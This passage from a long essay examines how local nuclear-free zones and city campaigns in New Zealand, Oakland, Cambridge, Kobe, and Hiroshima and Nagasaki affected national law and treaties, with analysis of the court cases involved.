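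The bill could not have become law in any case. It affected the rights of the Crown, so Parliament could pass it only if the governor-general recommended it. The governor-general had to follow the ministers' advice, and the ministers had refused. Waring's defiance threatened the government's control of Parliament more than it threatened the policy on ships. Two days later Muldoon called an early election.

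On the day of Prebble's speech, Labour's leader, David Lange, pledged a nuclear-free law, a renegotiated ANZUS treaty and a South Pacific nuclear-free zone created by treaty. Hannah reported in *Labour pledges N-free zone, A.N.Z.U.S. renegotiation* that Lange claimed "widespread domestic support" for this stance. Muldoon told Parliament he had no doubt that Labour would reverse its position once in office.

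Labour won in July. Three of the four main parties had opposed nuclear ships, and Temocin notes that together they took 63.4 percent of the vote. The election was not a referendum on the ships, because voters were also judging Muldoon's nine years in office, and one of the three was a new right-wing party that had broken away from National.

Lange looked for a compromise. American officials asked to send the USS *Buchanan*, an aging destroyer that ran on conventional fuel but could carry nuclear weapons. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Taking a nuclear-free policy to the world* describes it as potentially acceptable to both sides. Robie writes that officials had carefully prepared for the visit and that protest ruined the plan. Lange's party would not accept the plan either. When the American ambassador asked Lange to do more to promote a visit, he replied that President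 Reagan faced election every four years, but "I am potentially up for election every Thursday at caucus", the weekly meeting of Labour's members of Parliament. The government refused the *Buchanan* in February 1985.

The United States reduced its military co-operation that year and restricted the intelligence it shared. In 1986 it ended its obligation to guarantee New Zealand's security. *Ideology and the ANZUS Dispute* (Sinclair, 1998) explains that the Reagan administration feared other allies would copy the ban and make it harder to send the navy around the world. New Zealand kept its military ties with Australia and some arrangements with the United States outside ANZUS. The foreign ministry's history places the American downgrade after the 1987 law, but Sinclair's more exact dates show that the government passed the law after the United States had already reduced co-operation and ended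 its security guarantee.

The break has since narrowed, though New Zealand has not repealed the ban. The National Party had accepted the nuclear-free policy by 1990. In July 2025 New Zealand forces joined Talisman Sabre, a large exercise led by the United States and Australia, as Chatham House noted in *New Zealand should rethink its pivot towards the US* (2025).

### The Treaty of Rarotonga and the 1987 Act

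In August 1984, a month after Labour's victory, the leaders of the South Pacific Forum, a regional organization of governments, told officials to draft a treaty for a nuclear-free zone. The decision was unanimous, according to a report in Papers Past, and each country would decide for itself whether to admit nuclear warships. Lange also wanted to take the matter to the United Nations, but the other leaders did not support him.

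The Forum's thirteen members adopted the Treaty of Rarotonga on 6 August 1985. It prohibits them from acquiring, stationing or testing nuclear explosives. Article 5 leaves each party "free to decide for itself" whether to allow visits by foreign ships and aircraft (Pacific Islands Forum, *South Pacific Nuclear Zone Treaty*, 2024). The treaty therefore left open the issue over which New Zealand had broken with the United States.

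A newspaper report from that month, also in Papers Past, credits the treaty to an initiative by Australian prime minister Bob Hawke, who needed it to appease the left wing of his party. New Zealand had first raised the idea in 1973. *South Pacific Nuclear-Free Zone Treaty*, an entry in Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia, says Labour had called for such a zone by 1974. Both dates are years before Devonport's vote. The New Zealand councils' votes also don't explain why the other governments agreed.

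New Zealand might well have joined the treaty under Muldoon too. A councillor in Heathcote had opposed the local zone, arguing that Muldoon's government was already working toward a nuclear-free Pacific. Because the treaty permitted ship visits, it would not have required Muldoon to turn away any American ship. Labour's victory probably made agreement easier, but little in the treaty's text seems to depend on it.

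The local campaign has a stronger claim to have influenced the national law. New Zealand ratified the Treaty of Rarotonga on 13 November 1986, according to the Pacific Islands Forum's list of parties, *South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty* (1985), and the treaty entered into force that December. The New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act, which received royal assent on 8 June 1987, put that treaty and four older ones into domestic law. The Act also banned nuclear-powered ships, which the treaty did not require, and this ban applied only to New Zealand.

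### Rival explanations for the ban

The Disarmament and Security Centre says the zones put significant political pressure on national politicians. Robie goes further and calls Lange's policy a direct result of the mass peace movement. The peace researcher Owen Wilkes told him that Labour had no special devotion to pacifism and "simply responded to public opinion". Robie cites polls in which 74 percent of people favored banning nuclear-armed ships. But he was writing in 1986, after French agents had sunk the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbor and killed a photographer. If the polls were taken after that attack, they would be poor evidence of what voters had wanted in 1984.

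Much of this opinion came from anger at France, which carried out more than 40 atmospheric nuclear tests at its Pacific atolls between 1966 and 1974. In the 1960s more than 80,000 New Zealanders signed a petition for a nuclear-free southern hemisphere. In 1973 Kirk sent a frigate, with a cabinet minister aboard, to protest at the test site, and his government took France to the International Court of Justice. The zones did not create this feeling, but the French tests do not by themselves explain a ban on American ships. National governed for nearly nine years while the tests continued underground and American ships kept visiting.

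Sinclair explains the connection through ideology, arguing that the New Left, a radical movement formed in the 1960s and hostile to American foreign policy, came to dominate both the peace movement and, by 1984, the Labour Party. Most New Zealanders disliked nuclear weapons but wanted to keep the ANZUS alliance. In his account, committed activists directed the public's dislike at American warships and thereby won a ban that damaged the alliance. Sinclair openly criticizes these activists and disagrees with them about whom the peace movement represented, but he agrees that it secured the ban.

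The political scientist Amy Catalinac, quoted in Pearls and Irritations' *How and why New Zealand withdrew or was forced from ANZUS*, drew on interviews with 22 people involved in the dispute and on parliamentary debates from 1976 to 1984. She concluded that the main motive was a desire for more autonomy in foreign policy. That desire also predates the zones and could have led Labour to the same policy without them.

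Nelson's history shows how hard it is to tell who influenced whom. About a month after the city's vote, a deputation persuaded the surrounding regional council to declare a zone as well. The deputation included Sir Wallace Rowling, a former Labour prime minister. The following June, as Labour's foreign affairs spokesman, he presented the party's policy alongside Lange and said that Labour had spelled it out "ad nauseam in recent years". Rowling already supported the policy when he helped persuade the council.

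Labour's policy predated the zones, but the zones may have made it harder to drop. Muldoon expected Labour to abandon it, and Lange might have done so if he could. *Friendly Fire*, a history of the dispute, says Hawke told Lange that he seemed unconvinced by his own defense of the ban, and Lange replied, "That's right." The story comes from Hawke, who was angry with Lange at the time, but it fits Lange's remark about his weekly caucus and his search for an acceptable ship. Both suggest that Labour's members kept him to the promise.

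Those members represented districts where campaigners had spent three years collecting signatures. The canvassing probably mattered more than the declarations, because it showed politicians how many voters cared and left behind groups that could protest when the *Buchanan* was due. Sinclair notes that many small neighborhood groups appeared in the early 1980s and faded after 1985, so they were active at the time of the decision. The evidence does not include a written statement from the time by a minister or member of Parliament that the zones had changed his or her mind. The local campaign plausibly influenced the national ban, and the evidence for this is stronger than for its influence on the treaty, but nobody can separate the effect of the council votes from that of the marches, the harbor protests and the party's own convictions.

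### Why British councils got a different result

Manchester declared itself a nuclear-free city in 1980, before Devonport, and councils across Britain copied it. Schregel lists eleven founding members of their joint organization, including the Greater London Council and authorities in Scotland and Wales. British councils had far more to spend than Akaroa. They published booklets such as *Leeds and the Bomb*, and London budgeted £411,289 for a "peace year". In April 1984 Manchester hosted the first international conference of nuclear-free local authorities.

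British policy did not change. *Resist and Survive*, a study of Welsh protests, recounts that Margaret Thatcher's government bought the Trident missile system and accepted American cruise missiles on British soil. The cruise missiles left only after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty.

British councils had some practical power because national law gave them civil defense duties that they could try to refuse. According to Schregel's sources, *The Times* reported in October 1983 that the government would force nuclear-free councils to do the work, and the Home Office issued an ultimatum in 1986. Statewatch's *The New City Republics* (1991) summarizes a 1987 pamphlet by the scholar David Regan, which called the zones a threat to Western security and proposed taking civil defense away from local government where necessary. New Zealand's councils mostly avoided such disputes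 with ministers over their own duties. Schregel found that civil defense mattered less in their resolutions than in those of Britain, West Germany or the United States.

The main difference was who won the national election. Britain and New Zealand had similar electoral systems, in which one party usually governed alone, and the Labour Party in each country had adopted an anti-nuclear policy. British Labour fought the 1983 election on that policy and lost heavily, while New Zealand Labour won the following year. In New Zealand, the warships kept coming under Muldoon even as the number of zones rose from none to about 80, but the Labour government turned one away within seven months of winning the election.

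New Zealand Labour was also asking voters for much less. Muldoon's defense minister pointed out that the country had always been free of nuclear weapons, so a ban required no one to dismantle anything. Lange could say that New Zealand had "no obvious enemies". A British government that followed Manchester's example would have had to give up its own nuclear weapons and send home the American cruise missiles. West German towns that declared zones faced the same difficulty because there were missiles on their soil, and in 1984 the West German defense ministry published a booklet of arguments on the subject.

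New Zealand's lesser role in its alliance made the ban easier to adopt but limited its influence abroad. The United States could do without the country's ports, and it could punish New Zealand to discourage other allies from following. Lange understood this. According to Robie, Lange was anxious on a 1986 tour of European capitals not to appear to be exporting the policy, which disappointed peace campaigners who had hoped he would urge other Western countries to adopt it.

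## Local bans with legal force: Oakland, Cambridge and Kobe

By 1989 there were more than 160 nuclear-free zones in the United States. Most were as symbolic as New Zealand's, so nobody had much reason to challenge them in court. According to *The Constitutionality of Oakland's Nuclear Free Zone Ordinance* (Nevins, 1990), some would take effect only if a Soviet sister city also declared a zone. But a few cities passed ordinances with deadlines and fines, and when Oakland, California, tried to enforce its ordinance, the federal government sued.

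### What Berkeley and Oakland prohibited

Berkeley's voters acted first. The City of Berkeley's *Nuclear Free Berkeley Act* (1986) gave companies, laboratories and the university two years to stop any nuclear weapons work within the city. Until then, each had to file an annual report naming the weapon it worked on and put up a sign reading "NUCLEAR WEAPONS WORK CONDUCTED HERE". Each day of violation could bring a $500 fine and thirty days in jail, and the city could cut off services to anyone who ignored an order to stop. The act exempted unclassified research and teaching. But it counted administration as weapons work, so as written it covered the head office of the University of California, which ran the Livermore and Los Alamos weapons laboratories.

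In November 1988, 57 percent of voters in neighboring Oakland approved Measure T, a similar ordinance that a citizens' group put on the ballot. Oakland had more to prohibit. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oakland Ban Draws Controversy* mentions a naval depot in the city that stocked non-nuclear spare parts for nuclear weapons, and a Department of Energy office that oversaw design work at Livermore. Five nuclear-powered ships, including two aircraft carriers, were based next door in Alameda.

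Measure T's central clause gave everyone in Oakland two years to stop nuclear weapons work, including making components, storing weapons and doing classified research on them. The ordinance defined a "person" to include government agencies, so its wording covered the Navy and the Energy Department as well as private companies. Chicago's 1986 ordinance had avoided this problem by exempting the federal government. Chicago also had little weapons work to ban, since a survey of more than 300 local firms with federal contracts found none that did any.

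Other clauses prohibited nuclear reactors and the storage or reprocessing of hazardous radioactive material. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1989) reported that the city could not buy from or invest in nuclear weapons makers unless it had no reasonable alternative. Anyone moving weapons or radioactive cargo through the city had to announce it beforehand. Oakland Wiki, a volunteer-written local site, reports that the notice period was 45 days and that the city had to hold a public hearing on the safest route.

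Measure T presented these rules mainly as protection for residents' health, safety and economic well-being. It also declared that the people of Oakland wanted to end the arms race, a statement that later hurt the city's case in court.

### The federal suit

Most of Oakland's politicians had not supported the measure, but in May 1989 the city notified the federal government that it would try to enforce it, which no American nuclear-free zone had done before. The Justice Department sued on 6 September, in the first federal challenge to a local zone. It argued that cities had no authority over "any matter relating to the national defense", and that Oakland was interfering with interstate commerce, federal property and federal control of atomic energy. In its complaint, the department said the Navy's ability to supply and repair its Pacific fleet was at stake.

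In March 1990, before the judge ruled, the Department of Transportation found the cargo rules inconsistent with the federal law on hazardous cargo, which Congress had passed to prevent a patchwork of state and local rules. The *Index to Preemption of State and Local Laws and Regulations* (2014), compiled by the department's hazardous materials agency, PHMSA, cites the Oakland decision for the principle that federal law does not override a local statement of purpose.

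Judge Vukasin of the federal district court ruled for the government that August without a trial. He relied mainly on the war powers, the constitutional clauses that make Congress responsible for armies, navies and the common defense. He held that a city may not hinder national defense, and therefore struck down the ban on weapons work, the cargo rules and most of the restrictions on purchasing and investment. He also held that the Atomic Energy Act pre-empted Oakland's rules on military uses of atomic energy and on nuclear safety, and that the hazardous cargo law pre-empted the transport rules.

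Vukasin accepted that Oakland's interference would by itself be too small to endanger national security, but he objected to the ordinance's breadth and aim. He called it "clearly designed to interfere with, and encourage change in" federal nuclear policy, and said the country had learned from the Civil War that localities cannot exempt themselves from national law. His order did not cover two minor provisions, one allowing the city to post nuclear-free signs at its boundary and the other concerning its investments in US Treasury securities.

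The city chose not to appeal. The campaigners behind Measure T tried to appeal in its place, but the federal appeals court dismissed their appeal for lack of jurisdiction (Schroeder, 1992, *United States of America v. City of Oakland, California*). Vukasin had refused to let the campaigners join the original lawsuit, and they had not appealed that refusal in time. As a result, no appeals court decided whether Measure T was constitutional. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, but Nevins expected the expense of such a lawsuit to deter other cities anyway.

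Measure T did not affect any treaty. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed START in July 1991, Oakland had been under a court order for almost a year, and there is no sign that the negotiators took notice of the city.

### What Oakland kept

In June 1992 the Oakland council voted 9 to 0 for a replacement, Ordinance 11478, which reaffirms the nuclear-free zone "to the extent legally permissible" and exempts the federal government, the state and the Port of Oakland. Private companies need a permit for weapons work on other land, and the city manager may grant one only if the benefit to residents clearly outweighs the risk. The ordinance directs the city manager to request that federal agencies use designated routes for nuclear cargo. On reactors, it only directs the city manager to tell the authorities that Oakland strongly opposes them.

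The purchasing rules are more substantial. In sealed bidding, companies that do not make nuclear weapons get a 5 percent preference, unless this would cost the city an extra $10,000 or more on a major contract. For many contracts without competitive bids, the city must avoid nuclear weapons makers unless the alternatives are unreasonable or too expensive. The city also may not make new investments in these companies. The federal government does not appear to have challenged these rules, which are milder versions of ones that Vukasin had struck down.

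The purchasing rules affected a surveillance contract in 2013. East Bay Express' *Oakland Surveillance Contractor Lied On Official Documents* reported that the city had hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to build a surveillance center. SAIC had received at least $78 million since 2000 from the federal agency that oversees nuclear weapons research and testing. SAIC assumed in its proposal that Oakland would waive the nuclear rule. Only the council could do that, after a public hearing, and officials feared that a delay would lose the city a $2.9 million federal grant. SAIC instead signed a form, under penalty of perjury, stating that it did no nuclear weapons work.

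City staff looked into SAIC's weapons contracts only after a journalist discussed them on the radio that July. The city's compliance office then found that the company did such work, and the council reopened the second-phase contract to other bidders. The office's director had told a colleague in August that nobody had ever challenged a contractor under the rule or needed a waiver. The rule had apparently depended for 21 years on companies' own declarations. Privacy activists who opposed the surveillance center had obtained the emails that revealed this, so the rule mattered partly because it gave them another way to fight the project.

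The city then had trouble finding a replacement. Tavares, a local reporter, wrote that all four members of a council committee had doubts about the next contractor's links to nuclear weapons. One of them, Lynette Gibson McElhaney, complained that the best-qualified companies seemed to conflict with the city's values. The City of Oakland's *Sample Construction Agreement* still includes the policy of spending as little as possible with nuclear weapons makers. Losing Oakland's business may give a company as large as SAIC little reason to give up its weapons work.

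### Cambridge's order against nerve agents

Cambridge, Massachusetts, also stopped a military contractor's work, and its order survived in court. In the fall of 1983 the consulting firm Arthur D. Little began testing small quantities of chemical warfare agents there for the Department of Defense. The laboratory stood a few hundred feet from homes and a busy commercial district. City councilors were surprised to learn of the tests, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nerve-gas testing in Cambridge*, and all of them voted for a ban while a scientific committee studied the danger.

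In March 1984 Cambridge's health commissioner prohibited the testing, storage, transport and disposal of five substances: the nerve agents soman, sarin and VX, and the blister agents mustard and lewisite. The city commissioned two assessments. An outside consultant analyzed the hazards but declined to judge whether they were acceptable. A scientific committee thought an accidental release "unlikely but not impossible", and concluded that the research did not justify a lethal risk to the public. The commissioner then reissued the ban.

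The company sued, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, upheld the ban in August 1985. *Arthur D. Little, Inc. vs. Commissioner of Health and Hospitals of Cambridge* (1985) begins its discussion of pre-emption with a presumption in favor of local health rules. The company had to produce hard evidence of a conflict with federal law, and the judges found none. They considered any effect on national defense "speculative and indirect" because the Defense Department could do the same research elsewhere, including on its own bases. Congress had restricted some chemical weapons work but had passed no law promoting private research of this kind.

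Arthur D. Little also argued that other cities might copy Cambridge until the military had nowhere to get the work done. The judges called this too hypothetical, since only one other city had considered the question. They agreed that the company could not obey both the ban and its contracts with the Defense Department, but they refused to treat a contract as federal law. Otherwise, the department could exempt its contractors from any local safety rule by signing an agreement.

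Justice Lynch dissented because he thought the city had too little evidence. He pointed out that it had imposed the ban before commissioning the studies, and that the studies assumed larger quantities than the company had promised to use. He also noted that Arthur D. Little had spent about $1 million on a special laboratory with the city's knowledge and approval. He did not dissent on pre-emption.

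Cambridge had already used a local law to control laboratory research. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The city council imposed a moratorium on the riskier experiments and appointed a citizens' board to study them. The federal National Institutes of Health had just issued safety guidelines, but they bound only laboratories that received federal money. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that made the guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, including private ones, and added some requirements of its own. Congress considered regulating the research nationally that year but passed no law.

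Neither Cambridge measure influenced a treaty. Governments were negotiating a ban on chemical weapons in the 1980s and opened the Chemical Weapons Convention for signature in 1993, but the city's order dealt with where one company could test nerve agents and did not address whether countries should have them. The 1977 ordinance could not have affected a treaty on laboratory safety for recombinant DNA because none existed.

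### Why safety grounds fared better

When Vukasin struck down Measure T, he described the Cambridge order as a relatively narrow health and safety rule and did not reject the ruling that upheld it. The order named five substances and applied to private laboratories, whereas Measure T covered a whole category of military work and the government agencies that did it. Cambridge could win without asking a judge to question any defense policy, but Oakland's voters had said they objected to the policy itself.

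Nevins thought that a court using the Massachusetts reasoning might have upheld Measure T, because the military could still have used its own bases and the cargo rules only regulated shipments. This seems too optimistic, because the ordinance defined "person" to include the agencies that ran those bases. Nevins herself also distinguishes the two cases on the grounds that the Navy had good reason to move nuclear material through Oakland, while nothing made Cambridge a particularly suitable place for nerve agents.

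Courts can block a local rule even when its supporters cite safety. In 1985 New York courts blocked a proposed amendment to New York City's charter that would have kept military nuclear facilities out of the city. An appeals court held that a city could not hinder the deployment of weapons, even out of sincere concern for residents' safety. The state's highest court later decided the case on other grounds, so the appeals court's reasoning is not binding precedent.

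Cities also cannot base a ban on safety where Congress has reserved that subject for itself. The Atomic Energy Act lets states regulate nuclear energy only for purposes "other than protection against radiation hazards". In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear power plants because the state gave an economic reason, the cost of running out of storage for nuclear waste. Nevins criticizes Vukasin for not asking whether Oakland's economic reasons could have saved parts of Measure T. Those reasons could not easily have saved its rules on military work, a subject California's moratorium did not cover.

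A city may also need good evidence of danger. Oakland lost another case when it tried to keep coal out of a shipping terminal that a developer had a contract to build. In *Oakland Bulk & Oversized Terminal, LLC v. City of Oakland* (2020), the Ninth Circuit agreed with the trial court that the city had lacked substantial evidence of a substantial danger to health or safety. The standard in that contract dispute was tougher than the one Cambridge had to meet, because the Massachusetts judges had asked only whether there was any conceivable ground for the health order.

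### Foreign affairs and the city as a buyer

In the United States, the Supremacy Clause places the Constitution, federal laws and treaties above state and local law. Federal law pre-empts a local rule if Congress meant to control the whole subject, if nobody could obey both laws, or if the local rule obstructs Congress's aims. The Constitution also forbids states to make treaties and leaves foreign relations to the national government. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Supreme Court struck down an Oregon inheritance law because state judges were using it to pass judgment on communist governments, although no federal statute or treaty conflicted with it. Courts have seldom relied on that reasoning since. Pre-emption also matters for Bloomington's ordinance on superintelligence and for local limits on AI data centers.

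Cities have more freedom when they spend their own money. Courts often treat a city that buys goods much like a private customer, who can refuse to deal with a company for almost any reason. Oakland benefited from this when a federal appeals court let it continue boycotting the *Oakland Tribune*, holding that the city was engaging in political speech and not regulating the newspaper, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Oakland boycott of newspaper over union actions upheld* (1996). In 1989, about 15 American nuclear-free zones restricted purchases from weapons contractors. Takoma Park, Maryland, was phasing out police cars made by General Motors, then a large defense contractor.

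This freedom ends when a government uses its purchases to punish conduct that federal law already deals with. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin rule against buying from companies that repeatedly broke federal labor law. The leading case on foreign policy is *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000). In 1996 Massachusetts passed a selective purchasing law, which generally kept state agencies from buying from companies that did business in Burma. Three months later, Congress imposed its own sanctions on Burma and gave the president power to adjust or lift them. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the state law because it undermined the president's control over how much pressure to apply.

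The justices did not decide whether a selective purchasing law could stand if Congress had said nothing. Oakland's preference against nuclear weapons makers might be vulnerable to a similar argument, since it penalizes companies for work the federal government hires them to do. A resolution urging the government to change its policy would be much safer, because it regulates nobody and withholds no contracts.

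The Burma law had more to do with a treaty than anything Oakland or Cambridge did. The European Union and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization that the law broke an agreement on government purchasing that the United States had signed. The law therefore became a problem for American diplomats, but it did not change the agreement's terms.

### Kobe's certificates

The Japanese city of Kobe controls its own port, and since 1975 it has required foreign naval vessels to certify before docking that they carry no nuclear weapons. American warships visited 432 times between 1960 and 1974, according to Japan Press Weekly's *US applies for its warship to be permitted to call at Kobe* (2025). None visited in the next fifty years. A certificate would have broken the US Navy's policy of neither confirming nor denying that its ships carry nuclear weapons, so the city could keep the ships out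 without inspecting them.

The rule probably kept US Navy ships out of Kobe. The end of the Vietnam War in 1975 might have reduced visits anyway, but it cannot easily explain why the Navy stayed away for half a century while it continued to use other Japanese ports. The rule lasted much longer than the similar policy in Helsingborg, Sweden. However, it was only a modest inconvenience to the Navy, which had its own bases at Yokosuka and Sasebo.

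On 17 March 2025 the United States applied for the minesweeper USS *Warrior* to visit Kobe for supplies and shore leave. Peace groups and dockworkers' unions urged the city to enforce the rule. The ship docked a week later as about 120 people gathered at the wharf. Japan Press Weekly's *USS 'Warrior' arrives at Kobe wharf in disregard of 'Kobe Formula'* (2025) treats the visit as a breach of the rule, though the outlet sympathizes with the protesters. The U.S. Navy's *Warrior Completes Port Visit to Kobe, Japan* (2025) confirms the ship stayed two days and left on 26 March.

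It is unclear whether the city waived the certificate or accepted some other assurance, and whether it will ask the next American ship for a certificate. A minesweeper is unlikely to carry nuclear weapons, and the United States removed tactical nuclear weapons from its surface fleet in the early 1990s. City officials may therefore have seen little risk in letting this one in. But the rule had applied to every foreign warship, and campaigners will find it harder to insist on that after the *Warrior*'s visit.

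Of the three cities, Kobe came closest to affecting how a treaty worked in practice. American forces use Japanese ports under the two countries' 1960 security treaty and a related agreement, but Kobe's certificate rule kept their ships out of one major port for fifty years. Neither government changed the treaty because of the rule. Japan's national government never required such certificates, so the United States could keep its alliance with Japan and send its ships to other ports.

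## The mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the nuclear ban treaty

On 24 June 1982, at a United Nations disarmament session in New York, the mayor of Hiroshima urged cities to work together across borders to abolish nuclear weapons. He and the mayor of Nagasaki then invited cities everywhere to join them. Unlike Kobe, which could decide which ships used its port, the two mayors had no control over anyone's weapons, but they had the moral authority of representing the only cities ever attacked with atomic bombs. Through their organization, Mayors for Peace, they have tried to change international law.

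### What joining commits a city to

Mayors for Peace had 8,579 member cities in 166 countries and territories on 1 June 2026 and aims to reach 10,000 (Mayors for Peace, 2026). The annual fee is 2,000 yen (about $12 at the time), so the organization would collect only about $106,000 a year even if every member paid. Cities that don't pay remain members. A foundation in Hiroshima houses the secretariat.

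Joining Mayors for Peace commits a city to very little. The covenant, reprinted in the City of Hiroshima's *Mayors for Peace* (2015), calls for members to hold peace events and exhibitions of photographs from the bombings, and to send messages to the UN during its annual disarmament week. It does not require them to lobby their own governments, sell investments or pass laws. NuclearBan.US, an American campaign group, says the covenant commits a mayor to "make every effort…to achieve the total abolition of nuclear weapons", but the omitted words change the meaning. Mayors pledge to make every effort to create solidarity between cities, with abolition as the eventual aim.

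Membership also passes automatically to the next mayor, who may not know about it. The organization's American guide advises campaigners to check whether their mayor is already a member. The total therefore includes every city that has joined and not withdrawn, whether or not it is active.

Few members are in nuclear-armed states. In July 2015, those states together had 596 of the 6,733 members, or about 9 percent, including 67 in Russia and seven in China. Japan had 1,564 and Iran had 692. The United States had 245 members in June 2026.

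The UN registered Mayors for Peace as a nongovernmental organization in 1991, so its representatives can attend many disarmament meetings and submit papers, as any other campaign group can.

### The mayors at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague settles disputes between states and gives non-binding advisory opinions when certain UN bodies ask for them. In *Legal Challenges to Nuclear Weapons from Aotearoa/New Zealand*, Dewes recounts how she and other New Zealand campaigners sought an opinion on nuclear weapons. The idea came from a retired magistrate in Christchurch. In 1992 three international organizations of peace activists, physicians and lawyers launched it as the World Court Project. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 110 countries outside the Cold War alliances, took the question to the UN General Assembly in 1993, but NATO's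 nuclear powers put so much pressure on the movement's members that there was no vote. The following year the Assembly agreed to ask the court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

Only states and some international organizations may address the court in such a case, so the mayors needed a government to bring them. Japan's government was reluctant to call nuclear weapons illegal because it relied on American ones for its defense. In 1994 the Foreign Ministry had written in a draft statement to the court that using nuclear weapons was not necessarily illegal, but it removed the sentence after an outcry in Japan. Under pressure from peace groups, the government then included both mayors in its delegation.

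The mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki spoke before the International Court of Justice on 7 November 1995 as part of Japan's delegation. The diplomat Takekazu Kawamura went first. He said that using nuclear weapons was contrary to the spirit of humanity on which international law rests, but did not say it was illegal. He told the judges that the mayors were there to describe what had happened in their cities, and that any opinions they offered would be independent of the government's position. Takashi Hiraoka of Hiroshima and Iccho Itoh of Nagasaki described the deaths and injuries, and then both said that using the weapons violated international law. Their statements did not change the government's position.

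On 8 July 1996, the court found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict. Dewes reports this but omits the rest of the finding, which says that the judges could not decide whether a state might lawfully use the weapons in extreme self-defense, with its survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on the paragraph containing both parts, and the president's casting vote carried it. They agreed unanimously that states are obliged to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and to conclude those negotiations.

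The majority's reasoning describes the effects of nuclear weapons in general terms and does not quote either mayor. Judge Christopher Weeramantry, who dissented because he thought the weapons were illegal in all circumstances, quoted Itoh at length on people with burned skin dying along a river in Nagasaki. His opinion is good evidence that one judge paid attention to the testimony, but not that it affected the result. Governments also argued for illegality at the hearings. New Zealand's attorney general, for instance, told the court that any threat or use of the weapons would be illegal.

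The General Assembly has cited the opinion in annual resolutions calling for disarmament negotiations, and the treaty that governments adopted in 2017 repeats the obligation to negotiate almost word for word. The mayors took part in the case, but the campaigners and the non-aligned governments had brought it, and the judges could have written the same paragraph on negotiation without the mayors.

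### Abolition by 2020

In October 2003 Mayors for Peace launched the 2020 Vision, a campaign to eliminate all nuclear weapons by 2020. Its organizers wanted governments to take the weapons off high alert, start negotiating a convention to ban and eliminate them, and conclude it by 2015. They hoped to see the last weapon destroyed while survivors of the bombings were still alive.

In 2008 the campaign published the Hiroshima-Nagasaki Protocol, a short draft agreement meant to supplement the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the NPT, in force since 1970, five nuclear powers promise to negotiate disarmament and the other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The protocol would have required nuclear-armed states to stop acquiring nuclear weapons and preparing to use them, and to complete disarmament by 2020. The mayors wanted the NPT's 2010 review conference to adopt it.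 The conference worked by consensus, so any of the five nuclear powers could have blocked the protocol, and it was not adopted. The conference's final document did mention a nuclear weapons convention for the first time, but it attributed the idea to a proposal by the UN secretary-general.

The campaign was more successful at recruiting cities. According to Mayors for Peace's *Report on 2020 Vision*, membership grew from 554 cities in October 2003 to 7,974 in December 2020. The report acknowledges that the campaign did not achieve abolition. It attributes this to the nuclear-armed states, which were modernizing their weapons, and adds that the United States and Russia had stopped negotiating with each other. Most of the new members were in countries without nuclear weapons, and the covenant did not oblige members in nuclear-armed countries to press their governments.

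The report also says the number of warheads in the world fell from over 16,500 in 2003 to about 13,400 in 2020. However, the organization's own 2013 appeal estimated 17,300. The 2003 figure probably excludes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, in which case the actual fall was larger. Most of the fall came from the United States and Russia disposing of Cold War stockpiles, which they began doing long before the campaign.

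Mayors for Peace counts two of its four objectives, the start of negotiations and the conclusion of a convention, as achieved by the 2017 treaty. This is generous, because the campaign had called for a universal convention and no nuclear-armed state took part in negotiating the treaty.

### What cities added to the ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) bans its parties from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from letting another country station them on their territory. National governments and one large coalition, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), did most of the work to create it. The Arms Control Association's *Key Issues in Negotiations for a Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty* traces the talks to three intergovernmental conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people, held in Norway,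 Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014. In August 2016, a UN working group recommended negotiations. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa were among the sponsors of the resolution that started them, according to an ICAN briefing. ICAN had promoted a ban that willing states could adopt without the nuclear powers, much as other governments had banned landmines in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China.

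Mayors for Peace had asked for a different treaty, a convention that would set out how to dismantle nuclear weapons and verify their destruction. In a statement reproduced by the Toda Peace Institute, a Japanese-founded research body, the organization said it would support the ban approach while continuing to pursue more comprehensive measures. It noted that a ban left verification aside and that governments were badly divided over it.

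The organization therefore proposed a clause that would let the parties develop the treaty later, including its verification rules, so that nuclear-armed states might one day join. According to the Hiroshima Peace Culture Foundation's *English Newsletter 'PEACE CULTURE' No.78* (2017), the organization's secretary-general, Yasuyoshi Komizo, attended the 2017 talks and met the conference president, Elayne Whyte of Costa Rica, and the Austrian and Irish ambassadors. Frank Cownie, the mayor of Des Moines, Iowa, joined the delegation, although the United States government did not take part. On 7 July, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty, and it does allow the parties to agree on additional protocols for verified elimination.

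Mayors for Peace says in its report that "such an article was subsequently stipulated in the text". The timing fits this claim, and the organization had access to the right people. The foundation that runs its secretariat adds, in *Attendance at the UN Conference to Negotiate Legally Binding Treaty*, that states and other organizations received the proposal fairly well, but this is the proposers' own account. The United Nations' *2017 Review Conference of the Parties* page lists at least 39 papers from nongovernmental organizations at these talks, and several of the others also dealt with how nuclear-armed states would join or how the treaty's institutions would work.

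A simpler explanation is that the negotiators needed such a clause anyway. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the negotiators would have to leave most questions about elimination until later, because no state with nuclear weapons was taking part. Such a treaty would almost certainly have had some provision for adding to it. The mayors may have helped with the clause's wording or strengthened support for it, but no delegate is on record as saying so.

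The treaty's preamble also mentions the suffering of the *hibakusha* (Japanese for survivors of the atomic bombings). Mayors for Peace takes some credit for this too. But the survivors had their own organizations and had been speaking at UN meetings for decades, so the mention is stronger evidence of their influence than of any city's.

### Cities asking their governments to join

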